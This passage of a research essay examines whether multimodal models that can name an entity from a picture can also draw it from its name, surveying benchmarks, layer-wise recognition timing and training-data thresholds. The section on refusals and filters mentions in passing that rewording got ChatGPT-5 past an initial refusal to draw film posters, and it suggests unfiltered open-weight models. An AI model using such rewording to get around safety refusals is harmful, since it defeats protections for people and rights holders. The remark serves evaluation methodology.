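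The researchers kept only details that let GPT-6 Luna name the entity without seeing the picture. The improvement may therefore come from a link between the words "two keys" and the name, rather than between the picture and the name. Famous paintings and landmarks have many such details, but Halsey Welson's face does not have many.

Min and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to look for such details, using pictures of entities that were not in the tests. Its naming accuracy on ViQuAE rose from 41.6% to 45.4%. The same training without a reward for mentioning details reached 44.4%, so most of the gain came from general practice at naming. Neither version was trained on the test entities, so in some of the earlier failures the model must have had the link already but not used it. A fair test of naming should allow several attempts and report how often the right name appears.

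Some models may also have had little practice at producing names. In *A Generative Approach for Wikipedia-Scale Visual Entity Recognition*, Caron, Iscen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to write descriptive captions transfer poorly to naming entities. They built a training set of up to 55 million images by searching for pictures whose captions resembled the name of a Wikipedia entry, then replacing each caption with that name. Image-understanding data teaches a name only if the text includes it. A model could be trained on thousands of images of a palace captioned "an old stone building" without learning the palace's name.

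### Recognition that comes too late

Even when a model recognises the entity, it may do so too late to recall anything about it. A transformer processes its input in a fixed series of layers, and language models look up facts about a named subject partly in the early feed-forward layers, at the positions of the name. With a picture, the model first has to identify the subject. If that takes until the middle layers, the input has already passed through the early layers that help look up those facts.

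*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 14 vision-language models with its underlying language model or, if the model was trained on both images and text from the start, with the same model given only text. It excluded pictures whose subject the model couldn't name. Even so, 11 of the 14 answered fewer factual questions correctly from pictures than from text. LLaVA-MORE-8B scored 23% with pictures, against 41% for its language model. GPT-4o scored four points lower with pictures, two versions of Gemma 3 showed no drop, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored four points higher.

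To find out at which layer the identity appears, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict which of 50 ImageNet categories a picture showed. In three LLaVA-type models, the classifier did badly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, it did well from the earliest layers. ImageNet categories are not individual people or buildings, though, so their identities could appear at different layers.

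A second experiment tested whether the early layers matter causally. For questions that a LLaVA-type model got wrong and its language model got right, the researchers copied the output of the language model's early feed-forward layers into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the missing accuracy on average. Copying the same output to random positions recovered 16%, so roughly half of the effect depended on where the output was copied. Late recognition is probably part of the problem in these models, but most of the gap remained.

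Cohen and colleagues measured the timing differently, by running LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures and replacing the internal states of one with those of the other at a chosen layer. When they did this at layers up to about 20 of 32, the model usually named the entity in the inserted picture. At later layers it named the original entity, because the identity had already reached the positions where the model writes its answer. The switch came around layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in another. These layers are upper limits on when the models identify the entity, since they may do so earlier without passing the result on.

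For entities it could name, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the question gave the name and 27.6% when it had only the picture. The figures for Qwen2-VL were 47.6% and 43.3%. When asked for a pictured person's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture, as if they had stopped after identifying that person.

Writing the name down first gives the model another chance to look up the fact. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 28% to 43% with a prompt to reason step by step, and Pixtral-12B's rose from 36% to 48%, though LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by a percentage point. This may be one reason why most errors in Min and colleagues' study are failures of recognition, since all the models in that study reason in writing.

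None of this is a reversal failure, since neither step runs backwards. Comparing scores on factual questions with scores on drawing would count errors in the second step as naming errors.

### Drawing insects, palaces and cars

Drawing an entity from its name requires no separate fact about it, but has its own difficulties. *KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, covers 322 entities in eight domains. They include particular buildings, such as Bandinelli Palace, as well as species, vehicles, dishes and sports. Five people compared each generated picture with real photographs and rated its faithfulness from 1 (no similarity) to 5 (completely faithful).

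The table shows five of the eight domains. DreamBooth builds on Stable Diffusion and Instruct-Imagen builds on Imagen, but both also take reference pictures of the entity as input.

| | Vehicles | Cuisine | Landmarks | Plants | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.57 | 3.42 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 1.61 |
| DreamBooth | 3.88 | 3.23 | 3.06 | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| Imagen | 3.62 | 3.55 | 2.11 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
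| Instruct-Imagen | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 3.78 |
| Imagen-3 | 4.04 | 4.26 | 2.31 | 1.98 | 1.63 |

The reference pictures help to distinguish a missing link between name and appearance from limited drawing skill. Instruct-Imagen can draw a recognisable insect when given a picture, so Imagen's score of 1.54 is probably not due to insects being too hard to draw. Imagen seems not to have learned what the named insects look like. If 1 is the floor and Instruct-Imagen's score is the ceiling, Imagen covers 71% of the range for vehicles, 36% for landmarks and 19% for insects. Even these figures overstate what it has learned, because any ordinary insect looks a little like the right one. Asking for an insect with an invented Latin name would give a better floor.

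However, copying from the reference pictures may raise the ceiling. Instruct-Imagen, which uses reference pictures, followed the rest of the prompt only 46.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Imagen. When the prompt asked for a fly called *Promachus hinei* wearing sunglasses, Imagen drew the wrong insect with sunglasses, while the models with reference pictures drew the right insect but left out the sunglasses. Imagen-3's average faithfulness score was 4.08 on plain prompts such as "Photo of Bandinelli Palace" but 2.78 when it had to include other objects, so a comparison with naming should use the plain prompts.

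These ratings are for models from 2024 or earlier, and image generators have changed a lot since. The entities in *KITTEN* are still useful because they come from OVEN, the naming dataset that Caron and colleagues used. A researcher could therefore ask one unified model to name a photograph of Bandinelli Palace and then to draw the palace. Comparing the published OVEN and *KITTEN* results would not replace this test, because they come from different models.

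The entities should not be chosen by whether the model can name them, because testing drawing only on those it can name would bias the comparison. The GPT-4 test on celebrities and their parents had this bias. Venhoff and colleagues had good reason to discard the pictures their models couldn't name, since they wanted to study what happens after recognition.

### How many pictures a name needs

Models also draw rare entities worse than common ones. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find the imitation threshold, their term for the number of training images at which a text-to-image model starts to produce a recognisable likeness. Measuring it directly would mean training new models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, at an estimated cost of about $10 million, so they compared different people in existing models.

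The researchers used three versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. For each of 400 celebrities, they searched the captions for the name and used a face-recognition model to check whether the person was in the picture. They needed this check because only about 60% of the pictures showed the person or style mentioned in the caption. Some captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for instance, belong to pictures without her. The researchers then generated 1,000 images per celebrity, measured their similarity to the real photographs, and sorted the celebrities by number of training pictures. They used an algorithm to look for the first point where the average similarity jumped. They did the same for politicians and for two sets of art styles.

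| | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

When 15 people rated images of 40 celebrities, their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. But the method assumes, not quite correctly, that people with many pictures differ from people with few only in the number of pictures, and that every picture is equally useful. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, but generated images of her were still poor, perhaps because she was alone in only six of the 706. Among the less common names, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why the threshold for politicians is lower.

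Searching for one version of a name can also miss pictures under another. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a good likeness from only 172 pictures, but the researchers found another 12,177 when they searched for "Thandie Newton".

These thresholds apply to older models trained on billions of mixed images. Personalisation methods train on just a few photographs, so a model doesn't always need hundreds.

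Frequency also matters in the other direction. Verma and colleagues cite Udandarao and colleagues (2024), who found that multimodal models' performance on a concept correlates strongly with how often it appears in their training data. Min and colleagues describe a similar result from WorldVQA, a 2026 test in which rarer entities were harder to name. These results don't give a comparable threshold for the number of pictures at which naming starts to work, and that threshold would depend on how many wrong names the model has to rule out.

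A gap between naming and drawing can appear without any reversal failure if the two tasks need different amounts of training data. In a hypothetical example, a unified model might need 50 captioned pictures to name someone and 400 to draw them, and train on every picture in both directions. With 200 pictures of a person, it could name them but not draw them, because the link would exist in both directions but be too weak for drawing.

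Testing only very famous entities would probably not show whether a gap comes from unequal thresholds or a real reversal failure. These entities should be well above both thresholds, so a gap caused by unequal thresholds would disappear. A real reversal failure would probably disappear too, because the data on very famous entities is likely to run in both directions. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often each name appeared as something to predict and how often as a prompt.

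### Refusals, filters and hidden searches

Refusals can also lower a model's scores. A model that refuses to identify people in photographs will score badly on naming even if it could have given the name, and one that refuses to draw real people or protected characters will score badly on drawing. Nearly two thirds of the entities in PopVQA are celebrities, and Cohen and colleagues counted an entity as recognised only if the model gave the right name, so a refusal would count as a failure to recognise the entity.

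Min and colleagues' instructions for grading names distinguish a wrong answer from no attempt, which shows how often a model doesn't attempt an answer but not what it would have answered. With an open-weight model, researchers can measure the probability of the right name even if the model doesn't write it, although training a model to refuse may lower that probability too. The simplest solution is to choose entities that are unlikely to trigger a refusal, such as the insects, plants and landmarks in *KITTEN*. Rewording the request can also work, as it did with the film posters that ChatGPT-5 at first refused to draw, but it may change how well the model draws.

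A filter outside the model might block a finished picture, or quietly replace a person's name with a general description before the request reaches the image generator. Running an open-weight model without such a filter avoids this problem.

Filtering the training data is harder to detect. Suppose a developer removed named photographs of real people from the generation data but kept them in the understanding data. The model would then have learned those names only from photograph to name, so asking it to draw the people would test reversal. An outsider could not distinguish a failure on this test from a refusal or a lack of drawing skill.

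Web search can hide a gap as well as create one. Reference pictures raised the rating for insects from 1.54 for Imagen to 3.78 for Instruct-Imagen, which suggests how much this could matter. A product that looks up photographs before drawing could accurately draw thousands of species that its image generator has never learned. Similarly, a product that searches for a photograph's source could name subjects that its model has never learned to recognize. Researchers can prevent this by running the model offline or through a developer interface with its tools switched off. With a consumer product, they have to rely on whatever record of searches it provides.

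Finally, the judge can be wrong. On *KITTEN*, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how well a picture matched the entity had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.24 for CLIP similarity. But it rated the image generator Flux below Stable Diffusion, while people preferred Flux. Verma and colleagues abandoned one face-recognition model because it had trouble telling people from some demographic groups apart, which distorted the scores for those groups. Having people rate a sample from every type of entity would catch such errors. For naming, the judge needs a list of aliases, or it will mark "Thandie Newton" wrong when the reference answer is "Thandiwe Newton".

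Even with these controls, a gap in a released model would have several possible explanations unless its training data were public. Stable Diffusion's data is public, but the model outputs only images, so it can't be tested on naming. With a unified model trained on public data, researchers could look for pairs of entities that are equally common overall, where one appears mostly in the understanding data and the other mostly in the generation data. If the model named the first better and drew the second better, the direction of training would be a more likely cause than fame or difficulty.
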